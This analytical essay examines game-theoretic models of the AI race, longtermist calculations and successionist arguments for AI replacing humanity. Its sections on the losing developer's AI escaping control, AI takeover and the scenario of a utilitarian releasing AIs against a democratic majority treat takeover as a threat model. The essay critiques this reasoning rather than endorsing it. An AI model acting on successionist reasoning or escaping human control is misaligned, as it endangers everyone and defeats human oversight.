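*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race is a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma, using the assumptions of people who favour racing. They assume that superintelligence could overpower the armed forces of a nuclear state. If so, losing control of it would threaten the state that built it just as much. The paper also argues that superintelligence would give such an advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is when it would be hardest to control. In the terms of the post's model, whatever makes W large is likely to make |D| or p large too, so a person cannot argue for racing by raising the prize while leaving the danger unchanged.

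### Hurrying when someone will build anyway

In these models a pause means that nobody builds the AI. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the RAND research organisation, instead assumes that one of two countries will certainly build AGI. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to succeed receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an equal chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. If at least one accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c because of the added danger.

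Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from one half to 1 − x. This adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to its expected payoff, while accelerating subtracts c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c and a stag hunt if it is smaller. With invented values of A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 80 = 24. If c is 10, a country that accelerates alone gets 74, compared with 60 if both keep to the baseline. If c is 30, it gets only 54, so it should hold back if its rival does.

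The RAND report describes two possible games, despite its title. It also shows that the danger can matter without anyone giving up AI altogether. A country can slow down and still have an even chance of winning.

Abraham and colleagues also study a race that lasts for many rounds, in each of which AGI may or may not arrive. The countries can agree to keep to the baseline until one of them accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. In the example with c at 10, keeping the agreement is worth 60. Suppose that AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any round, and that both paces are equally valuable until it does. A country that breaks the agreement then has a 10 per cent chance of getting 74 at once and a 90 per cent chance of ending up in a mutual race worth 50. Breaking the agreement is therefore worth 52.4 on average, which is less than 60, so the country should keep it, even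 though a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma.

If the chance of AGI arriving in each round is above about 42 per cent, a country does better by breaking the agreement than by keeping it. Such an agreement is therefore easiest to keep while AGI seems far off, and it fails if either country can speed up without the other noticing.

### A pause in a state's own interest

Roussel and colleagues ask when a state that cares only about itself would benefit from pausing. Each of two states either races, with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, with no such risk if it wins. A state that pauses is slower but can still win, and only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe.

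Suppose two equal states are in a race, and each values a safe win at 1, a safe loss at 0 and a catastrophe at −C. Luck plays some part in who wins, as in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with decisiveness set here to 10. If both states pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, so its expected payoff is 0.5. A state that races against a pausing rival wins 82 per cent of the time, but its win has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, so its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). This is less than 0.5 when C is above 1.6, and each state then does better to pause if the other does.

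If the rival races, a state that also races gets 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15C. A state that pauses still has an 18 per cent chance of winning, and its victory would be safe, so it gets 0.18 − 0.82 × 0.15C. Pausing is better once C is above 8.9, and a state should then pause whatever its rival does.

The formulas in the paper's appendix give these thresholds for C:

| | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
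|---|---|---|
| **Equal states** | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| **Equal states, more luck (decisiveness 5)** | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| **Equal states, safe loss worth 0.3** | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| **Leader, ahead by 0.2** | 0 | 1.4 |
| **Laggard, behind by 0.2** | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Pausing is easier when luck matters more and losing is less bad, much as these conditions made teams more careful in the older models. But in an unequal race, one state can fear a catastrophe enough to pause while the other keeps racing. If C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader should pause whatever the laggard does, and the laggard should take advantage by racing, which gives it a 38 per cent chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion".

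The answer depends on how large decision-makers believe C is. Roussel and colleagues argue that this estimate is rising, citing polls, scientists' warnings, and the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. This evidence is indirect, since public worry does not show that officials would give up a lead. *The Selfish Moratorium* (2026), an essay based on their paper, concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect more benefit than harm from racing.

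### The "suicide region"

In all these models, a terrible enough catastrophe can make restraint rational. By contrast, Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two countries that are already racing, each able to deploy a powerful AI. Tan argues that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on whether a country should go first or let its rival do so.

Let V be the value of a working AI to the country that deploys it first, and I the cost of building it. Suppose the loser gets nothing. The payoffs are then:

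Go first: (1 − p)V − p|D| − I

Let the rival go first: −p|D|

The expected loss from a catastrophe, p|D|, is the same in both payoffs, because an uncontrolled AI would harm both countries no matter who built it. The difference between them is (1 − p)V − I. A country therefore does better by going first whenever V is above I/(1 − p), however bad a catastrophe would be. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

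A country can expect to lose by going first and still do better than if it let its rival go first. Going first has a positive expected value only when V is above (I + p|D|)/(1 − p). Between the two thresholds lies what Tan calls the "suicide region", where a rational country deploys its AI although it expects to lose by doing so. With p at 20 per cent, |D| at 9 and I at 0.1, the region runs from 0.125 to about 2.4. If V is 1, going first is worth −1.1 and letting the rival go first is worth −1.8. If the catastrophe is twice as bad, the upper threshold rises to about 4.6 but the lower one stays at 0.125, so the region grows and no country is deterred.

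Tan draws a discouraging conclusion about "warning shots", limited disasters that might frighten people into cooperating. Such a disaster could convince both countries that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought. But if the cost cancels, both would still go ahead, unless the disaster led governments to change the payoffs themselves. (Tan suggests doing this with liability for the first to deploy and a share of the prize for the loser.)

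The harm from a catastrophe no longer cancels out if a country thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Going first then has an extra value, which Tan calls the "saviour premium", equal to |D| multiplied by the difference between the two risks. If a country puts its own risk at 10 per cent and its rival's at 20, and |D| is 9, the premium is 0.9. As with the developer whose rival was a month behind, a worse catastrophe strengthens the case for going first if the rival's AI is more dangerous and weakens it if the rival's AI is safer. Tan does not discuss safer rivals, perhaps because few developers believe their rivals are safer.

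### Why both results are correct

The table of payoffs in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* shows Tan's result as well as the post's own. At a risk of 20 per cent, if the rival builds, building too yields −1.80 and pausing yields −2.60, so building is better by 0.80. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the payoffs would fall to −3.60 and −4.40, and building would still be better by 0.80. In general, the advantage of building is (1 − p)(W − L)/2, which does not depend on D, the severity of the catastrophe.

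If the rival pauses, building yields −1.00 and pausing yields 0. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, building would yield −2.80 and pausing would still yield 0. The harm counts against building in this case because pausing prevents the catastrophe altogether.

The harm from a catastrophe cancels out of the decision when the rival is sure to build, but counts in full when the rival would pause. The same is true in the RAND model, where a country whose rival accelerates gains 24 by accelerating too, whatever the value of c. Tan explains the disagreement with Abraham and colleagues in a similar way, saying that they study the choice before a race begins, whereas in Tan's game the race is under way and the rival is certain to accelerate.

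Tan's comparison with nuclear war shows how much depends on that assumption. In a nuclear standoff, Tan says, a country that holds back survives, so the threshold for striking first rises with the cost of war. Tan's formula for this threshold is the same as the one for the upper edge of the suicide region when the loser gets nothing. An AI race in which the rival would hold back therefore has the same solution as Tan's nuclear standoff.

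Real developers are rarely certain either way. Let q be the probability that the rival will build. Pausing is the better choice when what it saves if the rival pauses, (1 − q)(R − T), is greater than what it loses if the rival builds, q(P − S). With W = 1, L = −1 and D = −9, a developer should pause only if q is below these limits:

| Risk of catastrophe (p) | Pause if the chance that the rival builds is below |
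|---|---|
| **5%** | never |
| **11%** | 10% |
| **15%** | 37% |
| **20%** | 56% |
| **50%** | 89% |

Passing the crossover is therefore not enough on its own to stop a race. At a risk of 11 per cent the game is a stag hunt, but a developer should still build unless it is at least 90 per cent sure that its rival will not. Ash's fear of losing does not affect the crossover, but it does affect how sure Ash must be. At a risk of 20 per cent, Ash should build if the chance that the rival builds is above 56 per cent. If losing were as bad as a catastrophe (L = −9), that limit would fall to 20 per cent.

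If a warning shot made developers see a catastrophe as twice as bad, the limit at 20 per cent would rise from 56 to 78 per cent. Developers who were unsure whether their rivals would build might then stop, while those who were certain that their rivals would build would carry on as Tan predicts.

Belief in a race can therefore start one, as Arbel and Tokson warned. Grace's later essay *ai as a trojan horse race* (2026) separates whether people are racing from whether racing is in their interest. Grace imagines several cities, each hauling a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies do, when nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. A city has a poor reason to want the biggest horse if its reason is that the other cities are hurrying.

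But if the rival is sure to build, the cities' hurry matters and Tan's argument applies. Tan accepts that good monitoring could suspend it for a time, because a leader that knew its rival could not deploy for years could go back to asking whether its own AI was worth the risk. Tan expects this pause to end, however, when both are close to success, because a developer that is behind and sees its rival about to win may launch an unsafe system first. Restraint in the repeated RAND game also fails when AGI is likely to arrive soon.

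### When a second racer adds to the danger

When a rival is sure to build, the harm from a catastrophe drops out of the comparison between building and pausing only if two projects are no more dangerous than one. In the example with a risk of 20 per cent, pausing while the rival builds is worth −2.6. If both build and avoid a catastrophe, each is as likely to get 1 as −1, so building is worth −9 times the total risk. A developer should therefore stay out if its entry would raise the risk from 20 per cent to more than 29 per cent, because building would then be worth less than −2.6.

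A second project could add this much danger if the loser's AI can also escape control. If two systems each have an independent 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 36 per cent, and joining the race has an expected utility of −3.24. With the same W, L and D, and risks that are still independent, a developer should pause whatever its rival does if each system's risk is above one in nine.

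The discussion under *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* mentions this possibility, but the post assumes that the first superintelligence would defeat any later one or prevent its construction. That assumption fits the view that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage. If the winner's lead is smaller or shorter, as Arbel and Tokson expect, the loser may finish its own system, and the danger from that system counts too. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that accumulating dangers could create conditions for cooperation.

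Competition can also make the first system more dangerous, as it does in the 2013 model. In *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023), an article for TIME, Grace compares developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by treading carefully, but one person decides to sprint because someone else might do so less carefully. A second sprinter puts more strain on the ice under both of them. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves this out, because c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. In the earlier example, a second country gains 24 by accelerating, so it should hold back if accelerating would add more than 24 to the expected cost.

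Fear of a shared catastrophe does not stop a developer that hates losing enough. The example sets enmity at 0.2, which makes a rival's safe victory much less bad than a catastrophe. At an enmity of 1, the two are equally bad. With L = −9, pausing while the rival builds is then worth −9 and joining the race is worth −5.8, so the developer does better by racing even with the total risk at 36 per cent.

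### When waiting makes the rival safer

Pausing may also reduce the danger from the rival's own AI. Tan's formulas allow for this, but it plays no part in the cancellation argument. Tan assumes that the chance of success rises with the time spent on safety research, as 1 − e^(−λt), where t is the time and λ (lambda) is the rate of learning. But Tan compares going first with letting the rival go first at the same moment, so both carry the same risk.

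Suppose that the risk today is 20 per cent and the rival would not deploy until it had spent 50 per cent more time on research. By Tan's formula, the risk would then be 9 per cent. In the earlier example, where V is 1 and the loser gets nothing, going first today is worth −1.1 and letting the rival win later is worth −0.8. The developer might also still win in the meantime. A country deep in the suicide region should then wait, provided its rival really will take the extra time.

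A developer can also spend a pause on safety work that its rival could use. Grace gives an example in which the rival puts everything into speed. If neither side does any safety work, the AI has a 7 per cent chance of destroying humanity and a further 7 per cent chance of locking the world into a mediocre state. The rival is also somewhat more likely than the developer to waste a victory. Putting full effort into safety would cut the developer's chance of being first from 50 per cent to zero, but half of that effort would also benefit the rival. Grace finds that the developer should still put everything into safety, because making the rival's victory half as dangerous is worth more than a 50 per cent chance of winning with an unsafe AI.

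Grace thinks these models are probably not very good, and that small changes in the figures can reverse the answer. The payoffs used above are less favourable to caution than Grace's. With a risk of 20 per cent, W = 1, L = −1 and D = −9, joining the race has an expected value of −1.8. Pausing is better only if the developer's safety work cuts the risk from the rival's system, which the developer does not control, to below 10 per cent.

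The threshold of 8.9 in Roussel and colleagues' model also depends on a pause lowering the risk. A state that pauses against an equal rival that keeps racing has an 18 per cent chance of winning safely, which lowers the total risk from 15 to about 12 per cent. If a pausing state had no chance of winning, no value of C would make pausing the better reply, and Tan's result would hold again. An 18 per cent chance seems high for a state that has stopped work, though not for one that has only slowed down.

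Grace also reports that friends who favour racing usually reply that the rival may ignore the safety research and, even if its AI is safe, may use its victory badly. Survival may be unlikely whoever wins, but if humanity does survive, the winner's values could shape the whole future. On that view, a small difference between the possible winners could justify a lot of risk.

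## Counting everyone who might ever live

In the earlier examples, a catastrophe was usually nine times as bad as winning was good. Some philosophers would say that figure is far too low, because human extinction would kill everyone alive and also prevent all later generations from existing. On the impersonal view, the sum includes those possible lives along with present ones.

In *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, Avital Balwit defends counting everyone who might ever live. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Balwit compares a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people with one that kills everyone. The survivors of the first war might rebuild and, after several thousand years, fill the world with people again. After the second, nobody would ever enjoy anything again, which Balwit regards as a loss in addition to the deaths.

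The philosopher Émile Torres denies this in *A Harmful Idea*, a line-by-line reply to Balwit. Torres argues that nobody mourns "Jack", a person who could have been born twenty years ago but never was. Torres also quotes the philosopher Peter Singer, who says the impersonal view implies that an existing person's death is no greater a loss of value than a failure to conceive a child, if the two lives would be equally long and happy. No calculation can settle this disagreement, but we can use one to work out what follows from the impersonal view.

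### Why extinction outweighs delay

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many lives humanity forgoes by delaying settlement of the stars. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars (1 followed by 13 zeros). A computer powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10^17. The supercluster could therefore support 10^38 simulated human minds at once. If each life lasts a century, every century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives, or roughly 10^29 a second. Bostrom's more cautious estimate leaves out simulated people and assumes ten billion biological humans around each star, which still gives a loss of more than ten trillion lives a second.

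Bostrom concludes that reducing extinction risk matters more than speeding up progress, even though these numbers seem to favour the fastest possible progress. Extinction would eliminate a future that could last for billions of years, whereas a delay would only postpone it. Suppose the future lasts a billion years and every year is worth the same. A delay of ten million years then loses 1 per cent of the total, which is also the expected loss from one extra percentage point of extinction risk. Bostrom concludes that a one-point reduction in risk is worth a delay of over ten million years.

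The engineers with the one-in-ten system wanted two more years for safety work. By Bostrom's calculation, they should take the extra time if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than two in a billion.

The number of lives cancels out of this comparison, whether the true figure is ten trillion a second or far less, so only the length of the future matters. Balwit notes that a typical species' lifespan would give humanity hundreds of thousands of years more. If humanity had only 500,000 years left, one percentage point would still be worth a delay of 5,000 years.

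Bostrom assumes that future lives would be worth living, that a life counts no less because many others exist, and that welfare counts equally whenever it occurs. He thinks his conclusion would still hold if these assumptions were loosened somewhat, for example by mildly discounting future welfare or by adopting a theory in which only part of the good adds up across people. The forum entry *Astronomical waste* notes that writers now mostly use the phrase for the value that would be lost through extinction, although Bostrom coined it for the value lost through delay.

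### The rule of an acceptable outcome

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom later proposed, as a rule of thumb, that anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, which criticises the rule, counts a risk as existential if it could prematurely wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth, or permanently ruin most of that life's prospects.

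The rule favours going slowly whenever that makes an OK outcome more likely, and it removes most of the motive for racing. Two developers who follow the rule, and who each think the other's safe AI would lead to an OK outcome, have zero enmity. In the 2013 race model, they would both take full precautions.

The result is similar in the model of building and pausing, where the game becomes a stag hunt once the risk of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + |D|). Suppose that winning now only brings a good future ten years sooner than a joint pause would. By Bostrom's figures, ten years are worth one hundred-millionth of what extinction would destroy. The threshold is then a risk of about one in a hundred million, far below any estimate that worries people.

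William MacAskill and Guive Assadi object that the rule ignores how good an OK outcome is. In *Against Maxipok* (2026), they imagine a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero but lock in authoritarian control, making the whole future 5 per cent worse. The expected value of the future would be 95 per cent of the maximum with this government and 99 per cent without it. The rule favours the world government, but the expected utility calculation that inspired the rule does not.

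MacAskill and Assadi trace the problem to an assumption that possible futures fall into two clusters with little in between. They think instead that early choices, such as the values people build into powerful AI, could permanently make the future somewhat better or worse. If they are right, who wins a race could matter a great deal, even if every contestant's AI is safe.

### When the same reasoning favours a race

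Few people who accept Bostrom's argument can stop AI by themselves. Balwit says many longtermists would slow technological development if they could, but try to steer it because they cannot stop it. Some of them work with AI companies' safety teams. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Singularity Paradox* describes AI company staff who would rather be doing anything else, but who go to work because they believe AI will kill everyone without them. Someone who believes this can take an argument for slowing down as a reason to race.

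Consider a developer that puts the risk of extinction at 20 per cent if it launches its own system and at 25 per cent if its rival launches first. (These match overall estimates of the danger from AI that Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) attributes to Elon Musk and Dario Amodei. Musk's was an upper figure, and Amodei's was for things going "really, really badly".) Let the developer's own safe success be worth 1, extinction 0 and the rival's safe success v. The developer's options are then worth:

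Launch first: 0.80

Let the rival launch: 0.75v

If the rival's future would be just as good, v is 1 and launching first is better by 0.05. With Bostrom's cautious figure of 10^23 people alive at any time, a future of a billion years contains about 10^30 lives, so the difference is 5 × 10^28 lives. The roughly eight billion people whom the launch puts at risk barely affect a calculation on that scale, and the developer's profits and legal duties have no effect on it.

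But the size of the future multiplies the stakes of both options equally. It gives no reason to launch rather than let the rival launch, and only makes everything else look trivial. If the developer is wrong about who is safer, and its own risk is 30 per cent, launching first loses the same 5 × 10^28 lives. The choice depends on a small difference between two risks that nobody can measure, which is a poor basis for endangering everyone.

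The developer may also be able to wait. Suppose that if both sides pause for ten years, they can finish the safety work and share a system with a 10 per cent risk. That is worth 0.90, less one hundred-millionth for the delay. If the rival breaks the pause and launches, the developer gets 0.75v. The middle column of this table shows how likely the rival's launch must be before pausing becomes the worse choice. The last column shows the highest risk the developer should accept from its own system if the rival is certain to launch should the developer hold back.

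| Value of the rival's safe future (v) | Pause if the chance that the rival launches is below | Highest risk worth taking to beat a rival that is sure to launch |
|---|---|---|
| **1 (as good as the developer's own)** | 67% | 25% |
| **0.8** | 33% | 40% |
| **0.5** | 19% | 63% |
| **0.1** | 12% | 93% |
| **0 (no better than extinction)** | 11% | anything short of certain extinction |
| **−1 (as bad as the developer's own is good)** | 6% | even certain extinction |

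If the developer expects its rival to use the future about as well as it would itself, it should pause unless the rival will probably launch. If the developer expects the rival to waste half of the future's value, it should pause only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that the rival will pause too.

### How bad the rival's future must be

Extinction ranks above the rival's safe victory only when v is below zero (enmity above 1 in the 2013 model), which means that misery would outweigh everything good in the rival's future. An ordinary dictatorship would not meet this condition, because many people alive today live under dictators, and Bostrom considers it an undemanding assumption that human lives are typically worth living.

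The rival's regime must also last. If a tyranny made life worthless for a thousand years and then fell, the loss would be a millionth of a billion-year future, and v would be 0.999999. On the impersonal view, a temporary defeat is therefore almost unimportant. People who fear what a rival's victory would do over the next few decades cannot support that fear by appealing to trillions of future lives.

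A developer might still reach a negative v by giving some probability to a permanent hell. Suppose it thinks the rival's future would probably be half as good as its own, but might be as bad as its own would be good. Then v is negative only if the chance of the bad future is above one in three. If the bad future is ten times worse, a chance of about 5 per cent is enough. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) suggests that artificial minds might be capable of bliss or misery entirely outside human experience, so nobody can rule out a future that bad. But nobody has a good way to estimate its probability either, and a developer that wants to win has an incentive to overestimate it.

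The last column of the table is more worrying than the case for certain extinction because a developer could have reason to risk extinction without thinking that its rival's future would be worse. If it thinks the rival would realise a tenth of the future's potential, it should accept a 93 per cent risk of killing everyone to win.

Bostrom's rule of thumb makes this worse. A permanent tyranny that destroys most of humanity's potential counts as an existential catastrophe, just as extinction does. A developer that followed the rule strictly would therefore treat a rival's victory that led to such a tyranny as no better than extinction, even if billions of people would go on living tolerable lives. It would take any risk short of certain extinction to prevent that victory.

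### The argument for being replaced

So far, this report has assigned extinction a value of zero. Successionists disagree because they think the AIs that replaced humanity could be a good outcome in themselves. The idea is old in robotics. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes a 1989 article in which the roboticist Hans Moravec "cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last century" and offers to help the process along.

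According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), Google co-founder Larry Page has called superintelligent AI "just the next step in evolution" and reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction as "speciesist". Jacobin also quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), saying that people "should not resist succession".

Not all successionists reason from expected utility. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, lists other motives in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024). Some people are angry at humanity for harming other species, some see AIs as humanity's children, and some care more about their own projects than about anyone's survival. Accelerationists such as Guillaume Verdon want more intelligence in the universe, whether or not anyone enjoys it.

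The version that belongs here is utilitarian, and it has three premises:

1. Some AIs will have welfare, and it counts as much as an equal amount of human welfare.
2. AIs could get far more welfare than humans from the same resources.
3. The best future is the one with the greatest total welfare.

It follows that in the best future, the resources go to AIs. Shulman and Bostrom write that once such minds exist, a simple utilitarian who could count on everyone's compliance would hand everything over to them and let humanity perish when it was no longer useful.

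The first premise combines a moral claim with a factual one. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if two beings function in the same way and have the same conscious experience, they have the same moral status, whatever their bodies are made of. This moral claim is hard to reject, because anyone who denies it would have to explain how favouring humans differs from favouring one racial group. The factual claim, that AIs will have experiences at all, remains unproved. Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably designed AI could be conscious, but an arms race might well produce one that is not.

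For the second premise, Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways in which a digital mind could get more welfare out of its resources than a human can. People could copy such minds in moments and run them on hardware that costs less to maintain than a human body. The minds might think thousands of times faster than humans, fitting thousands of years of experience into one year. They might also feel stronger pleasures, since engineers need not copy the human imbalance between pain and pleasure. Evolution made pain more intense because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal can improve them nearly as much.

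A forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, objects that the paper conflates the claim that a single digital mind could get more from its resources than any human with the claim that digital minds could together outweigh humans by being more numerous. The difference doesn't matter to a utilitarian, who counts only the total, but it matters to anyone who thinks the small claims of many should not always outweigh the strong claims of a few.

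The third premise is the most disputed, but someone who rejects it may still face difficult choices. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a universal basic income. If digital minds had an equal right to it and could multiply at will, equal payments would soon fall below what a human needs to live. Digital minds with equal votes would also outnumber humans at every election. These problems are reasons to share resources or limit copying, neither of which requires anyone to accept extinction.

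### Why even a successionist should wait

Even if all three premises are true, they do not justify risking an AI takeover to save time. Let u be the value of the future that escaped AIs would create, as a share of what people could achieve by keeping control and choosing carefully which minds to create. The calculation so far has used u = 0. If u is one half, a joint pause that lowers the risk of takeover from 20 to 10 per cent gains 0.05 of the achievable value instead of 0.10, which is still worth a delay of 50 million years. Even if u is 0.99, the pause is worth a delay of a million years.

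A successionist has a reason to hurry only if u is about 1 or higher, meaning that AIs that escaped by accident would create a future at least as good as any that people would plan. That is hard to believe of a system that pursues an arbitrary goal and may feel nothing. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes a similar reply to Page. Backing off from superintelligence for now would protect living people and give non-human minds a better chance of a good future.

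The successionist can answer that people might keep control and then refuse to create happy AIs. Shulman and Bostrom note that many views would count this refusal as an existential catastrophe, since it would forgo most of the future's potential value. If humanity were certain to refuse forever, u could be well above 1. But this assumes that every later generation would also refuse, and waiting a few decades would do little to make that happen.

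Belief in a good succession can also lead a developer to accept more risk to beat its rival. If the rival is sure to launch with a 25 per cent risk, and the rival's safe future is worth 0.8 to the developer, the highest acceptable risk in the table is 40 per cent. If u is one half, it rises to 55 per cent, because a catastrophe is now less bad for the developer while the rival's safe future is still worth only 0.8.

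### Sharing the future

Shulman and Bostrom favour sharing resources with digital minds over handing them everything. They compare three policies: all resources go to humans, all go to digital minds, or digital minds get 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. To a utilitarian, the last policy is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving digital minds everything. Humans might find it more than 90 per cent as good as keeping everything, because 0.01 per cent of the resources in such a future would be vastly more than humanity has now. Both sides would therefore lose little by agreeing to share. Shulman and Bostrom also favour sharing because either side's moral theory might be mistaken, and because a bargain is safer than a fight.

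The bargain would be hard to maintain once digital minds outnumber people. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold it. They worry that designing a mind to consent may be wrong, just as engineering a child's preferences might be. Limits on copying trouble them less, because societies would surely also restrict reproduction if humans could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste.

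The proposal protects humanity with little sacrifice, but that protection counts for little under utilitarianism alone. A strict utilitarian would give up the human share if insisting on it reduced the chance of the good future by more than about one in ten thousand. The bargain is secure only if the people who make it also care about something besides total welfare.

### Are utilitarians in AI companies a danger?

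The AI Frontiers essay *Suicidal Compassion* (September 2026) argues that total utilitarians have great influence in AI companies, that their theory could recommend replacing humanity, and that the US public should view the theory's influence there as a "severe insider threat". It describes Shulman and Bostrom's compromise as leaving humans in a terrarium while AIs get the cosmos.

The essay's only figures are Critch's estimates that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and that about 5 per cent accept it because they think AI will be fitter to survive. The essay classes the first group as utilitarian and the second as accelerationist.

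In a 2024 post, Critch gave a similar estimate, writing that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent, seemed to feel okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals. The estimate covered every kind of successionist. It was an impression from talking to hundreds of colleagues, not a survey, and those colleagues may not be typical of the field. If the two groups in the essay do not overlap, they add up to 15 per cent, above the top of Critch's earlier range.

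The figures don't measure how many AI professionals are utilitarians either, because someone can think AIs morally superior without believing that only total welfare matters. Some of Critch's colleagues said that humanity probably does not deserve to survive, which sounds more like contempt for people than a calculation about happiness. The figures also cover AI professionals in general, while the essay's accusation is about the people who lead AI companies.

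The essay's evidence about those leaders is mainly their personal ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Dario Amodei once shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, who helped found some of the movement's main organisations and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Amanda Askell, who leads work on the personality of Anthropic's models, was once married to MacAskill. These ties are very weak evidence of anyone's moral theory, and even weaker evidence that anyone would be willing to see humanity die.

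The essay has better evidence about how people in this movement define the problem. It reports that Bostrom's institute sometimes distinguished risks to all Earth-originating intelligent life from risks to humans. In a footnote to the *Discussion Thread* for a debate on the effective altruism forum, the organisers similarly defined "our" extinction as the extinction of all such life, on the grounds that most of the future's expected value probably lay in worlds where digital minds flourish. People who think this way would not regard a happy succession as extinction, but they could still regard an actual AI takeover as a terrible risk, for the reasons above.

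The essay also cites people who would let AIs make important decisions. The philosopher Matthew Adelstein wants to hand control to "philosophically reflective AIs", and Tom Davidson of Forethought wrote that a human takeover might be worse than an AI one. The essay acknowledges that Davidson was comparing AI control with rule by a single person, so the comparison is little guide to how Davidson would rank AI control against democracy.

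The essay concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse human extinction, but argues that they might risk it if they had to choose between human survival and an enormous amount of welfare. If the public voted to keep humans in charge forever, a utilitarian who thought this would waste nine-tenths of the future's value might release AIs to prevent it. The table supports the logic of this, since a rival future worth 0.1 can justify a 93 per cent risk, and the "rival" could be a democratic majority.

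The essay therefore shows that the theory can be dangerous, but not that company leaders hold it in this strict form or would act on it. Better evidence may be hard to get. An xAI employee, Michael Druggan, lost his job after posting successionist opinions, and the essay suggests that others keep quiet to avoid the same outcome. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, thinks that few people want AI to supplant humans but that those who do are very influential, though this too is an insider's impression.

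The essay recommends replacing utilitarianism with an approach that weighs others' welfare by how closely one is connected to them. Shulman and Bostrom had anticipated this approach six years earlier and doubted that it would always favour humans, because people may become closer to the AIs that advise and assist them than to strangers on the other side of the world.

### Does this reasoning license atrocity?

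Torres also makes a broader accusation, which applies even if no AI ever has feelings. If the future contains 10^30 lives, an act that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 10^24 of them in expectation, which outweighs the harm done by almost any crime. Torres warns that people who took this reasoning seriously could end up supporting nuclear first strikes or worldwide surveillance, and cites an example by the mathematician Olle Häggström in which the reasoning leads to a nuclear attack on Germany. Torres also quotes Singer, who says that longtermism can provide "a rationale for doing almost anything" to improve the odds that humanity survives and spreads beyond Earth.

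Torres illustrates the problem by comparing two people. Joey hides a bomb that will kill a million people in a thousand years. Suzy invents something that will prevent a million people from being born in a thousand years. If only the total matters, the two have done equal harm, and anyone willing to torture Joey to stop the bomb should be willing to torture Suzy. Torres thinks torturing Suzy would obviously be wrong.

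Balwit answers that Torres quotes selectively. Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk should be priority "one, two, three and four", but began the sentence with "For standard utilitarians". Bostrom was working out what that theory implies and, according to Balwit, does not hold it. Torres replies that the criticism is of the view, whoever holds it. That seems fair, because a developer could adopt the calculation without Bostrom's reservations.

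Balwit also points out that longtermists donate to charity and work to prevent nuclear war, and that their organisations publish warnings against doing harm for a good cause. Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, said in Farsight's *Treacherous Utopia* that one should judge what people believe and do, and that he had never met a longtermist who condoned violence. In the same article, Torres compared longtermism with utopian movements that turned to mass killing. Sandberg replied that any ideal can become dangerous, including religion and social justice, and that this is no reason to give it up.

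These answers are reassuring about the longtermists Balwit and Sandberg know, but they don't limit the calculation itself. By that calculation, Miller's imaginary president should still kill a billion people for the sake of trillions. Balwit proposes moral uncertainty as a limit, arguing that since nobody knows which moral theory is right, people should avoid extreme acts that only one theory supports.

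Whether this works depends on how people combine the theories. Suppose the president gives the impersonal view only a 1 per cent chance of being right and multiplies the lives at stake by that chance. If the attack lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million, it still saves 10^22 expected lives, and the billion deaths hardly matter. Shulman and Bostrom warn that some ways of handling moral uncertainty imply that one should give everything to digital minds even while thinking that this is probably a mistake. They find it more plausible to set aside some resources for each theory.

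Sandberg likewise recommends dividing one's efforts among moral theories, so that at least some of the work does good whichever theory is right. This is sensible advice for a charity, which can split its budget, but a developer deciding whether to launch can't divide its choice in the same way, because the risk of extinction would fall on everyone, including people who reject the impersonal view.

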